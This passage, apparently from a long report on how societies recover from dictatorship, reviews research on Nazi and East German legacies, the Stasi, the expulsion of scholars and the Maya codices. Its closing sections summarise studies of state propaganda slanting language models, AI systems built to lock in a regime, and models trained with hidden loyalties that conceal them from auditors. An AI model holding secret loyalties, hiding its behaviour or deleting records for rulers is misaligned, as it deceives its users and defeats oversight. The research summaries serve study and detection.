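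Most of the direct effect has disappeared as older generations have died. People born in the 1930s made up about 17% of the sample, so their excess of 5.8 percentage points raised the national share of committed anti-Semites by about one point. Those still alive are at least 86, so little of that increase remains. Generational replacement has not removed the differences between towns, however. Little more than 2% of all respondents were committed anti-Semites in the third of districts where the anti-Semitic parties had been weakest before 1914, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they had been strongest. This difference had persisted through every change of regime since the Empire.

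Some of the difference would have existed without the Nazis and so belongs to the baseline. But Voigtländer and Voth also found a lasting effect of the Nazi years themselves. In places where the children of the 1930s had become most extreme, people born after 1945 were also more anti-Semitic, even after adjusting for the votes cast before 1914. The same held for people born after 1975. These people were born too late for Nazi schooling and presumably learned from parents, teachers and neighbours who had been through it.

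### East Germans and the state

Communist East Germany taught its citizens to look to the state for security and ran an economy that made them depend on it. After 1990 they lived under West German law. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used an annual survey of the same households to see whether their attitudes changed too. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in each of five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, raising a family and needing care. Anyone who answered "only the state" or "mostly the state" counted as favouring state responsibility.

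East Germans, meaning everyone who had lived in the east before reunification, were 14.5 to 17 points more likely to favour the state in 1997 than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs and families. The east was also poorer, and people in poor regions gain from redistribution even if they are not poor themselves. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that transfers between German states could account for about a quarter of the gap. They attribute the rest to life under communism, and two findings support them. East Germans were more inclined than West Germans to think that social conditions decide how a person's life turns out, as communist doctrine held. The gap in support for the state also grew with age. It was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975, depending on the question, and 21 to 49 among those born in 1930 or earlier.

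By 2002 the gap had closed by between 2.3 and 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln extended the trend in a straight line, which they acknowledged was a strict assumption, and forecast that the two populations would agree some 20 to 40 years after reunification, or between about 2010 and 2030. They then repeated the analysis with only the people who had answered in both years. The gap closed by about a third less in this group, so they attributed two thirds of the convergence to people changing their minds and one third to younger generations replacing older ones.

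The survey repeated the questions in 2017, and the forecast had largely failed. With the new answers included, the estimated gap in 1997 is 14.8 to 17.8 points. It had narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points by 2002, but by only 4.4 to 11.5 points in total by 2017. Among the 2,327 people who answered all three times, there was no statistically significant convergence after 2002. On support for the unemployed, for example, the gap narrowed by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the whole sample, but by only 0.5 points in this group. Most East Germans who changed their minds had done so within about a dozen years of reunification.

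### A forecast of 98 years

Support for the sick shows how this affects a forecast. The gap was 9.8 points in 2017, and it had closed by 1.5 points in the previous fifteen years, or 0.1 points a year. At that rate it would take 98 more years to close, until 2115. The same method gives 144 years for support in old age and 208 years for support for people who need care. It gives a closing date of 2025 for support for the unemployed, and no date for support for families, where the gap had stopped closing.

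The 2115 date is much less precise than it looks, because it depends on a small difference of 1.5 points between two survey estimates, which could easily be due to chance. If the true difference were 2 points, the gap would take 74 years to close, and if it were 1 point, 147 years. If it were zero, the gap would never close.

Assuming a straight-line decline is also a choice. The gap might instead shrink by the same proportion each year. It fell from 11.3 points to 9.8 in fifteen years, and at that rate it would halve about every 73 years. It would still be nearly 4 points in 2115, and would take about 240 years from 2017 to fall below one point. Because it would never reach zero, a historian would have to decide how small a gap is small enough to ignore.

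Neither calculation accounts for why the gap is closing. The 98-year figure comes from a sample of people born before 1989, the youngest of whom would be about 127 in 2115. Once people stop changing their minds, the rate of recovery depends on who dies and on what their children believe. If children born after reunification had grown up with the same attitudes whether their parents came from the east or the west, the gap would close when the last East Germans who remember communism died, probably before 2090. It would never close if those children had inherited their parents' attitudes completely. Forecasting recovery from a regime's teaching therefore requires an estimate of how much children inherit, which a trend line fitted to their parents cannot provide.

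Part of the convergence came from West Germans moving towards the eastern view. Between 1997 and 2017 they came to favour the state more on all five questions. By 2017, 69% of them thought the state should be mainly responsible for looking after the unemployed, compared with 74% of East Germans.

### What parents pass on

The 2017 survey included 867 people born between 1990 and 1999, none of whom had lived under communism. Those with at least one parent from East Germany leaned more towards the state on all five questions, but the difference was clear only on support for families and, less firmly, for the old. On those two questions, it was about as large as among older respondents. Being born in an eastern rather than a western state made no detectable difference once parents' origin was taken into account. Any inherited attitudes seem to have come from home more than from schoolmates or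 neighbours.

Young people whose mother or father said they favoured the state were more likely to favour it themselves, on every question. This was true in western families too, so the pattern is not specific to communism. Families pass on political opinions of all kinds, and the regime had changed the opinions that eastern parents passed on.

The evidence is thin. Two differences out of five in a sample of this size might be partly luck, and most people with eastern parents were also born in the east, so it is hard to separate the effect of home from the effect of place. But even a rough estimate of inheritance is useful. If children take on half of the gap that separated their parents from everyone else, a gap of 10 points becomes 5 among the children and 2.5 among the grandchildren, and within a century it is too small to matter. If they take on nine tenths, more than a third of the gap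 remains after ten generations, or about 300 years.

Anti-Semitism in Germany shows both fast and slow change. Extreme views fell back to about 3% among people born after 1950, so most children did not inherit the extra anti-Semitism that Nazi schooling had produced. But the differences between towns have lasted for a century. One likely reason for the quick fall is that post-war Germany taught its children that the Nazis had been wrong about Jews, whereas nobody had a comparable reason to teach young East Germans that the state should not look after the sick.

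Families also pass on beliefs during a dictatorship, which can protect people from indoctrination. Children in towns with little history of anti-Semitism absorbed less of it from Nazi schools, presumably because of what they heard at home. Nazi rule lasted twelve years, so every child had parents who had grown up before it. After a century of rule, no child would have such parents, and families would pass on only the regime's beliefs.

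### Whether the two Germanies were alike

All the East German findings depend on the assumption that the two populations would have held similar views if the country had never split. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) give several reasons to doubt this in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*. The Allies agreed on the border between the Soviet and western zones in 1944, rather than drawing it where their armies stopped. It followed the old boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces, so it divided regions with different histories.

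Becker and colleagues used data from the 1920s to compare the counties that later became East and West Germany. Blue-collar workers were 36% of the labour force in the west and about 47% in the east. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 25% of the vote in the west and 41% in the east, and the Communists' share was about twice as large in the east. Eastern Protestants went to communion less often, and more eastern women had jobs outside the home. Many of these differences remain among counties within 100 kilometres of the future border.

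About a fifth of the eastern population left for the west between 1945 and 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Those who left were better educated than the West Germans they joined and more likely to be self-employed, and a later survey found that they wanted a smaller role for the state. About half a million people moved from west to east, some of them convinced communists. East Germans might therefore have favoured a larger role for the state in 1997 even if communist rule had not changed anyone's beliefs.

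Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had foreseen part of this criticism. They noted that incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war and that Social Democrats led in about as many constituencies on each side in the 1898 election. Becker and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point, because the county figures for the 1920s are more detailed and closer in time to the split. A stronger reply is that East Germans changed their minds between 1997 and 2002. If the gap came only from who lived in the east, each person's opinion should have stayed the same after reunification. The gap was also widest among those who had spent longest under communism. Becker and colleagues accept evidence of this kind and think communism had some lasting effect on political attitudes, though perhaps one smaller than the raw gap.

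The 2017 results weaken the reply, however, because the gap stopped changing, as one would expect if the remainder predated the regime. The pattern by age is ambiguous too, since the oldest East Germans also grew up closest to the 1920s, when the east already voted further to the left. The regime probably caused most of the gap that faded quickly and some unknown part of what is left.

This changes the forecast again, because the baseline may never have been a gap of zero. Suppose that without communism East Germans would still have been 5 points more in favour of state support for the sick. Recovery would then be complete when the gap reached 5 points, and at 0.1 points a year that would take 48 years, about half as long. (The people who left before 1961 complicate this too. They left because of the regime, so their absence is part of its legacy, even though it changed nobody's opinions.)

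### Informers and trust

Comparisons within East Germany avoid many of these problems. One such comparison concerns surveillance, which an AI-enabled tyranny would use heavily. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular staff in the 1980s and some 142,000 unofficial informers, who made up 0.84% of the population. The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Most citizens knew that informers existed, but not who they were.

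Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how Stasi informers affected the people who lived among them. Comparing heavily and lightly watched places would mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers where it expected trouble. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Almost everything in East Germany was run from Berlin, but each Stasi district office chose its own methods, so these neighbours could have very different numbers of informers. The researchers also predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district, so that their estimates reflected only the district office's methods.

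The average East German county had 38 operational informers per 10,000 people, and counties ranged from 12 to 103. Having 14 more informers per 10,000 people, or one standard deviation, lowered trust in strangers after reunification by about 0.1 of a standard deviation. That is close to the loss of trust in the Cambodian communes with the most killing. The additional informers also reduced the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points. Monthly income was 84 euros, or about 5.6%, lower, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They also had 0.28 fewer years of education, which would explain about half of the lost income by the usual estimates of how much schooling raises earnings.

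The timing suggests that people lost trust before the economic harm began. Political interest and engagement were already lower in heavily watched places just after reunification, but differences in income and unemployment appeared only in the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues also found lower turnout in 1990, which they take as a sign that the damage dates from the time of the spying rather than the later shock of learning who had spied. When they adjusted for trust and political engagement, the effects on schooling and the other outcomes became small or statistically uncertain, though this check cannot prove which caused which.

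The findings arguably depend a lot on the method. Across all counties, without the border comparison, those with more informers had slightly more trust. Lichter and colleagues think this is because the Stasi placed more informers in places that were already more trusting and more promising. That is plausible, but it means the result appears only after the adjustments. The study also covered few districts, and the effect on self-employment became doubtful under stricter statistical tests, though the other effects held up.

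They then estimate the Stasi's economic effect on the east as a whole. Removing every informer from an average county would be a fall of 2.84 standard deviations, which by their figures would raise wages by about 17%. Since the gap between eastern and western wages was 39%, they conclude that the Stasi could account for up to around half of the difference in economic performance. This estimate is very uncertain because every county had informers, so the calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. The margin of error on the income estimate alone would put the Stasi's share of the wage gap anywhere from about 15% to nearly 80%.

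The legacy seems to be fading. The effects were smaller among people born from 1974 onwards, who spent only part of their childhood under surveillance, and several had weakened by the late 2000s. Lichter and colleagues could not say whether distrust passes from parents to children, as opinions about the state seem to, because too few people born after 1989 had answered the questions.

Lichter and colleagues doubt that electronic surveillance would do the same harm to trust between people. A tapped phone does not show anyone that a friend is an informer. On this reasoning, a tyranny that watched its citizens through machines might leave them more willing to trust one another than the Stasi did. Their trust in institutions and in the machines could still suffer. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the American government in 2013, many people told pollsters that they had changed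 how they used their phones and computers.

### Damage and difference

Hatred of Jews, support for state pensions and reluctance to trust strangers are all legacies of a regime if it caused them, but they are not equally bad, and some may not be bad at all.

Anti-Semitism is the easy case to judge. Anti-Semitic beliefs are false, and people who hold them want to deny other people equal rights. Teachers passed these beliefs on to children who were too young to evaluate them, under a regime that silenced anyone who might have objected. Germany would have recovered something valuable if these beliefs had become as rare as they would have been without Nazi rule.

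People in free countries also disagree about how much the government should do for the old and the sick. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accept that most people might prefer some East German arrangements to West German ones, but add that West Germans should then prefer them too, unless they lacked information. West Germans may well have lacked it, since most had never lived under those arrangements. Loyal communists were not the only East Germans who wanted the state to do more. In 1997, East Germans who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 that brought down the regime also favoured the state more than West Germans did on most of the questions.

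Some differences may even be improvements. Becker and colleagues review studies finding that East Germans hold more equal views of men's and women's roles than West Germans, and that girls in the east fall much less far behind boys in maths than girls in the west do. These differences partly predate communism. Someone who thinks women should have the same chances as men would regret seeing the east converge on the west here, even if a dictatorship helped create the differences.

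How people acquired a belief does not settle whether it is damage left by a dictatorship. West Germans also got most of their opinions from the society they grew up in, and nobody thinks that this makes those opinions worthless. The real objection to a dictatorship's teaching is that it punishes people for arguing the other side, so a better test might be whether people keep a belief after years of hearing it freely criticised. By 2017 East Germans had heard 27 years of free debate and many still favoured the state, so by this test their view is simply an opinion. But the elderly anti-Semites also pass the test, after half a century in which they could have learned better. Their belief is damage because it is false and leads them to wrong other people, however they acquired it.

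Distrust does not fit either description neatly. In East Germany it was sensible to be careful about what one said to a colleague, and someone who trusted everybody could have lost a career. This caution became harmful when it outlasted the informers, because people who found it hard to trust strangers lost work and income. Most of them would presumably be glad to be rid of their distrust, which can't be said of people who favour state pensions. Distrust harms the distrustful people themselves, and they did not need to believe anything false to acquire it.

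A difference in survey answers between two populations does not by itself show that a regime did damage. If a regime had taught the whole world the same thing, it could have done damage that no such comparison would reveal. There would also be no equivalent of West Germany, the larger society that East Germans joined in 1990, which thought differently and whose views some of them came to share. People might still find old books and reason their way out of what they had been taught, if the regime had left them able to change their minds and had not fixed their values by design. But they would have to start by doubting something that everyone they knew believed.

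## German science after 1933: lost scholars and lost knowledge

A tyranny can also destroy human capital, the knowledge and skills that people carry, by killing or driving out those who can run a laboratory, try a case or read an old script. The Nazis did this to German universities. Allied bombs later wrecked many of the same universities' buildings, so researchers can compare the effects of losing scholars with the effects of losing buildings.

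### Who lost their posts

In April 1933, less than three months after Hitler came to power, a new law let the government dismiss civil servants for their politics or their descent, and one Jewish grandparent was enough. Grüttner and Kinas explain in *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* that the law spared men who had fought at the front in the First World War and officials who had held their posts since before August 1914. The Reich Citizenship Law of 1935 ended these exemptions for everyone it classed as a Jew, and in 1937 the government turned on academics with Jewish spouses. Very few escaped dismissal. Friedrich Tobler, a botanist in Dresden with a Jewish wife, kept his chair because he was an expert on fibres and the army wanted him. The Nazi governor of Saxony removed him in March 1945, two months before the Red Army arrived.

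Historians long disagreed about what share of their academics the universities lost, with estimates from about 15% to 39%. The highest came from a 1956 study that compared the staff of 1931 with the staff of 1938 and so also counted people who had died or retired. Grüttner and Kinas went through the files of universities and ministries and found 901 dismissals at 15 universities, about a fifth of the teachers there. Grüttner later completed the count for a book on the universities under Hitler. In a review of that book, the historian Rüdiger Hachtmann gives the total as 1,199.

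Frankfurt and Berlin lost more than a third of their teachers, but Tübingen lost only 4%, largely because it had appointed so few Jewish scholars. Of the 901 scholars who lost their posts, about 72% lost them because of their own descent and 9% because of their spouse's. The rest were mostly social democrats, liberals, outspoken conservatives and Christians who resisted Nazi control of the churches. Grüttner (2022) adds in *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45* that fewer than a third of those dismissed belonged to the Jewish community, so the regime classed as Jewish many people who did not call themselves Jewish.

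Physics lost Max Born, James Franck and Erwin Schrödinger, and philosophy lost Ernst Cassirer. According to the historian Rainer Nicolaysen, the social sciences and the newer branches of other subjects suffered far more than average, and whole schools of theory disappeared from German universities. These fields had flourished under the Weimar Republic, and many of their leading figures were Jewish or committed to the new democracy.

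Of the 1,199 scholars, 719 emigrated, mostly to the United States and Britain, and 480 stayed. Among the 901 whom Grüttner and Kinas traced, the regime killed 38 and another 36 took their own lives. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal et al., 2024) found that dismissed Jewish academics were more likely to emigrate if they had ties to colleagues who had left in 1933 or 1934, and that they tended to follow these colleagues to the same places.

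### People and buildings

Successful university departments attract both good scientists and good laboratories, so it is usually hard to tell which a department needs more. The economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) got round this problem in *Bombs, brains, and science* by studying the Nazi dismissals and the wartime bombing. The Nazis dismissed physicists, chemists and mathematicians for reasons unrelated to how their departments were doing, and which departments were bombed was largely a matter of chance. Waldinger compared the published research of departments that had lost many scientists with that of departments that had lost few, then compared departments with more and less bomb damage in the same way.

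Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. The standard deviation measures how widely departments differ. On a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 moves a middle-ranked department to about 42nd from the bottom out of 100, and a fall of 0.05 moves it to 48th. The bombed departments had caught up by 1961, much as the bombed cities did. The departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly fifty years after the dismissals.

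The difference in duration matters more than the difference in size. Suppose the loss from the dismissals stayed at 0.2 standard deviations from 1933 to 1980, while the loss from the bombing shrank steadily from 0.05 in 1945 to nothing in 1961. The dismissals would then have reduced research output by more than twenty times as much in total as the bombing. Berlin lost about 35% of its teachers. If its science departments lost the same share, and if the effect grows in proportion, their output fell by 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move an average department down to about the 24th percentile.

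People might be harder to replace than buildings. A department can work in borrowed rooms while builders repair its own, and people still know how to build a laboratory after a bomb destroys one. A good physicist takes decades to train, partly by working with other good physicists. Professors also choose the next professors, so a department that has lost its best judges of talent may go on appointing weaker people.

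The dismissals also opened up posts for younger academics, and Grüttner notes that most of the regime's supporters in the universities came from this group. Someone who won a chair in 1935 at the age of 35 could expect to keep it into the 1960s. After the war, as Hachtmann recounts, the established professors had no interest in calling the émigrés back, and only 106 of the 719 returned. About a tenth of those teaching at German universities in 1933 therefore stayed abroad for good. Part of this legacy came from a choice Germans made after the regime fell, and a determined successor government might have shortened it.

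Political appointments explain only some of the decline. Hachtmann reports that expertise counted for more again from 1936 or 1937, and that 53% of the people appointed to chairs in 1937 and 1938 were not party members. Even a committee that chose only on merit had fewer good candidates to choose from.

Ukraine seems to be a second example. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, conclude that the loss of scientists accounts for most of the fall in Ukrainian research since the Russian invasion. They advise spending reconstruction money on keeping scientists in research and bringing back those who have left.

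Waldinger's comparison has limits, because losing ten per cent of scientists is not equivalent to losing ten per cent of buildings. A mathematician in the 1930s needed little more than a desk and a library, whereas some modern laboratories hold instruments and samples that took a team decades to assemble. Losing those could do more lasting harm than losing a lecture hall did. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, observe that economists who want to raise research productivity usually recommend more trained people and easier access to earlier knowledge, so equipment may have had less attention than it deserves.

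The departments that lost the most scholars had been more willing than others to appoint outsiders, and some of their lead might have faded even without the dismissals. Berlin's university then came under communist rule, which could also have held it back.

A comparison between departments also does not measure Germany's overall loss. If a gifted student who would have gone to Göttingen went to Munich instead, the gap between the two grew but Germany lost nothing. But as with the Cambodian communes, the comparison misses any damage that hit all departments equally. Funding shifted too, and Hachtmann points out that the regime spent heavily on science for rearmament, but mostly at institutes outside the universities.

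### Knowledge that moved and knowledge that burned

The world lost much less than Germany did. An émigré physicist could keep teaching and publishing in America, and after 1945 German students could read the results. Grüttner writes that by the second half of the war, leading Germans had realised that the émigrés were a considerable gain to the Allies, including in military research. Some knowledge was lost, such as the unfinished work of those who died and whatever the 480 who stayed would have taught their students. But most of it moved abroad, which was possible only because countries outside the regime's control could receive it.

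The Maya of Yucatán, in what is now Mexico, had no such refuge for their books. In 1562 Diego de Landa, the head of the Franciscan friars there, learned that baptised Maya were still worshipping idols. According to Archaeology's *Acts of Faith* (2025), the friars and their assistants investigated 6,300 people, many of them under torture, and at least 157 died. In July, at a public ceremony in the town of Maní, Landa made condemned Maya smash thousands of their own sacred objects and throw them on a bonfire. The fire also burned 27 codices, folded bark-paper books that recorded details of Maya ritual.

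The Spanish destroyed more than 100 Maya codices during the colonial period, according to *Archaeology*. According to NOVA's *Time Line of Decipherment*, Landa alone burned hundreds, if not thousands. The figures differ so much because no catalogue of the books survives, so nobody knows how many are missing. Only three codices of undisputed authenticity remain, according to UNC Libraries. They survived in Europe, out of the friars' reach, and are in Dresden, Paris and Madrid. A fourth turned up in Mexico in 1965, and most scholars now accept it as genuine.

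Landa's campaign lasted only a few months. Yucatán's first bishop, Francisco de Toral, arrived that October, stopped it at once and overturned the sentences. He could free people from years of forced labour, but he had no other copies of the books. (Landa himself returned as bishop after Toral's death and resumed the persecution.)

The Maya lost both the contents of the books and, in time, the ability to read the script. Scholars later recovered much of that ability, thanks partly to Landa. He had asked Maya speakers to write down the glyphs for the sounds of the alphabet, and in 1566 he included the results in an account of Yucatán. According to UNC Libraries' *Diego de Landa (1524–1579)*, a French priest found a manuscript of the account in a Spanish library and published it in 1864. Even then, most scholars wrongly believed that Maya writing did not record sounds, which delayed decipherment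 for close to another century. Scholars can now read much of the script in the surviving codices and on stone monuments, but they cannot recover the 27 books burned at Maní. A small key may be enough to recover a lost skill, but recovering a lost text requires a copy.

Extra copies make a book much more likely to survive if they face separate dangers. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance of losing the book is then 90% with one copy, about 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰), and about 0.003% with a hundred. But if the same friars are searching for all the copies, the dangers are no longer separate, and the hundredth copy adds much less safety, so one copy abroad protects the book as well as many copies at home.

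### Starting an institution again

German universities stayed open throughout, kept their names and libraries, and filled the empty posts, so outwardly little seemed to have changed. Restoring them meant finding good people, and in 1945 such people still existed, both abroad and among those who had taught before 1933. The Maya schools for scribes had no surviving teachers to draw on. People who read the script today, including Maya who have taken it up again, learned it from modern scholarship, and nobody can say how closely their reading resembles what a scribe learned from his teacher.

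Courts probably depend on the experience of the people who work in them at least as much as universities do. A successor government can reprint an old constitution in a day if one copy survives, but a working court also needs judges who know how to weigh conflicting testimony and will refuse a minister's request, and officials who expect to obey its rulings. The Nazis carried out the dismissals through laws and decrees, so lawyers who trained in those years might have known procedure thoroughly without ever having seen anyone use it against the government. But some judges had trained before the Nazis took power, and one who qualified in 1930 was only about forty when the regime fell.

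After a century of tyranny no such judge would be alive. The successors would have to bring in people from a country that still had them, as Cambodia did when Vietnam helped it reopen its schools, or work from written descriptions. An archive is easier to rebuild, since anyone can learn cataloguing from a manual. But newcomers trained this way would not know, as experienced archivists do, which files should be on the shelves but are missing.

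### One owner for every copy

Nobody could now destroy a literature as Landa did, because copies of most published texts are stored on computers in many countries. A worldwide regime would have less need to destroy texts if it controlled the archives and AI models that people consult. The surviving copies would have little effect on what people believe if nobody saw them.

Control of the press already affects AI models. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues started with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long runs of words from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, and found matches in about 3.1 million documents. This was 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the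 collection, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of the state's text.

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what commercial models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of twenty-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as large a share as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

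To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model whose original training data included little Chinese, on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy, asked in Chinese, was that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democracy. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable to the government, but the effect was weaker.

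Commercial models show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues put political questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them blind. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. In a comparison of 37 countries with a language largely their own, commercial models tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English when the country's press was less free. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, has since repeated the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models had also memorised far more of the state's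 phrases.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their evidence. They could not train a commercial model without state media to see how its answers would change, and further training of a small model is an imperfect substitute. People who write in a country's language may also like its government more for reasons other than censorship. Those reasons are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the Llama 2 experiment the scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates.

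These states influenced models they neither owned nor regulated, and Waight and colleagues think the influence was accidental. A worldwide regime would own the models and could shape them on purpose. It would also remove the means of detecting a slant. The researchers could measure the slant in Chinese answers only by comparing them with answers in English. If one government controlled the press in every language, the answers might all agree, and their agreement would seem to confirm that they were true.

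### Telling a false record from a true one

Some of the successors' best evidence might come from the regime's own records, since rulers who lie to the public still need accurate information for their own use. Grüttner and Kinas used Nazi ministry files to count the dismissals, and the numbers of people Landa's friars investigated and punished come from Spanish legal records. An AI-enabled tyranny would presumably keep even fuller files on its people. Successors who captured them intact would know a great deal, but officials who expected the regime to fall would have every reason to delete the files, and an AI system still loyal to the old rulers might do it for them.

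Captured files need checking against sources that the regime did not write. In the 1930s an American sociologist, Edward Hartshorne, counted dismissals mainly from published staff lists and the papers of a British society that helped refugee scholars. He found 386 at four universities up to April 1936. Kinas later found 385 using official files. The totals are so close partly by luck, since Hartshorne counted five too many at Greifswald and five too few at Halle. But the two counts also agree closely on Berlin and Frankfurt, which is very unlikely to be chance because they come from largely separate evidence.

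Even honest records can be wrong. Hartshorne's table of universities contained misprints, many libraries lost the correction slip, and historians copied the errors for decades. Other records are false for understandable reasons. Gerhard Lassar, a Hamburg lawyer whom the Nazis had dismissed, poisoned himself in 1936, and the family doctor attributed his death to bad fish because his widow feared losing her pension. Grüttner learned the truth in 1988 from a friend of the family, but a historian working a century after the death would have no such witness.

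Physical remains outlast witnesses and are harder to alter. In 2015 workmen digging drains in Maní found thousands of pieces of smashed incense burners, some mixed with charcoal, which archaeologists identified as the remains of Landa's bonfire. An analysis of 20 pieces suggested that most of the burners came from Mayapán, an abandoned city nearby, and two or three from as far away as northern Belize. Landa may therefore have collected old idols from ruins elsewhere to exaggerate the idolatry around Maní. The evidence is thin, since the Maya also traded these burners, but it lets historians question the official account without relying on anything Landa wrote.

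Digital records leave fewer traces of this kind, and AI could make forgery more thorough. A human forger who changes one document usually overlooks others that contradict it, whereas a regime with enough AI workers could rewrite all of them to match. One defence is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If people had printed the fingerprints of important archives in books before the regime took power, and some of these books survived, a successor could check whether a file had changed since the printing. The check would not show whether the file was true to begin with. The successor would also need to establish the age of the book, because the regime could print fingerprints for its own forgeries.

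The same applies to AI models. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular training text without damaging the model. A successor therefore could not count on correcting the regime's models and might have to train new ones, which would require text from before the regime or from outside its control. A hidden model from before the regime would be even more useful, because it could answer questions about how courts and universities used to work. But it would contain nothing about the years of tyranny. For those, the successor would have to depend on the regime's files, the memories of people who had lived under it, and whatever evidence was still buried.

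## Citizens and AI systems designed to be loyal

A model trained on state propaganda gives slanted answers, but it does not act to keep anyone in office. A regime with better tools could design AI systems, and perhaps even people, to work for its survival. No past dictatorship could do this, so the evidence consists of arguments about what future technology will allow and experiments on today's models and people.

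### A constitution with machines to enforce it

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest account of how a regime could do this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

The regime first has to settle what its rules mean. Written rules become inadequate when circumstances change, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. A regime could instead train an AI system on its constitution, let the system question the founders about hard cases for as long as necessary, and save the result. When a dispute arose a century later, officials or other machines could start up the saved system and ask it.

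Then the regime needs a way to enforce the rules. In the version in MacAskill's essay for Forethought, either the AI runs the country itself or the regime builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to the stored system. These machines would also stop anyone from building others that did not obey.

The saved system must also survive, which is the easy part. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit and uses the majority value. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%. Engineers have much more efficient methods. Keeping whole copies in distant places would guard against larger accidents, as it does for books.

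The hardest step is checking later systems against the original. A system that governs has to learn about the world, and learning may shift its aims. The regime could frequently reset most systems to a tested state, and have systems with less exposure supervise the few that need long experience. For a grave decision, it could start several copies of the original and give each the evidence in a different order. If their verdicts differed, the decision would depend on the order, which should not matter. A vote among many copies removes random drift, but copies that share a flaw will make the same mistake. If some topic kept leading loyal systems to doubt the founding principles, the regime could keep them away from it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy or technical progress.

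Finnveden and his co-authors are confident that a regime could keep its goals stable, but that depends on alignment, the still unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They reply that a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem, since human-level systems would be enough and it could spend heavily on checking them without fear of falling behind a rival. The reply is reasonable, but the original system used for checking knows nothing that has happened since it was made, so whoever briefs it can influence its ruling. Having other copies judge the briefing reduces this influence but doesn't remove it.

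### Subjects who approve

MacAskill thinks the population of a future dictatorship is much more likely to endorse its rulers than to feel the secret hatred that people usually imagine, because the rulers will have designed it to. Most of the beings created after the arrival of advanced AI would probably be AI systems, and their makers would choose the systems' preferences. With enough knowledge, a state might choose the preferences of human children too. It would not need to watch such subjects, because it would know they would never rebel.

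Some people might even make themselves permanently loyal. A zealot who wanted to prove his loyalty could give himself a desire to obey his leader and a desire to keep that desire, and after that no argument would change his mind. MacAskill also imagines Stalin filling every post in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. This might not work, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, because people want many things for themselves in particular, so copies of one person can come into conflict over who gets them. Each copy of Stalin, for example, might want to rule the others.

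Such a regime could still fall, perhaps in a war against an equal power or because the ruler died before the work was finished. But even if the ruler were dead, the regime would not really have ended while its machines still enforced its constitution. Suppose, then, that the enforcement has stopped and that a well-meaning successor government, rather than a faction or a foreign army, controls the machines. That government inherits AI systems trained to serve the old regime, people whom AI taught or persuaded to support it, and perhaps beings created to support it.

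### Finding a loyal machine

A secret loyalty is much easier to find if the tester knows whom it serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its users, operators or auditors being told. Researchers can already train open models to have such loyalties and to pass tests that rely on questioning alone. One deployed model from a leading developer also turned out to consult a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Defenders can test for loyalty to a suspected person by asking the model the same question about that person and about others, then comparing the answers. A successor government would have an advantage over most auditors here, because it would already know to test for loyalty to the fallen ruler.

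Without such a clue, auditing is still unreliable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at what it was hiding. One of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58.0% when it had the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Models trained on examples of their hidden behaviour were harder to catch than models trained on documents describing it. Later investigators should do better than the small model used here, Claude Haiku 4.5, but a regime's systems would be more capable too.

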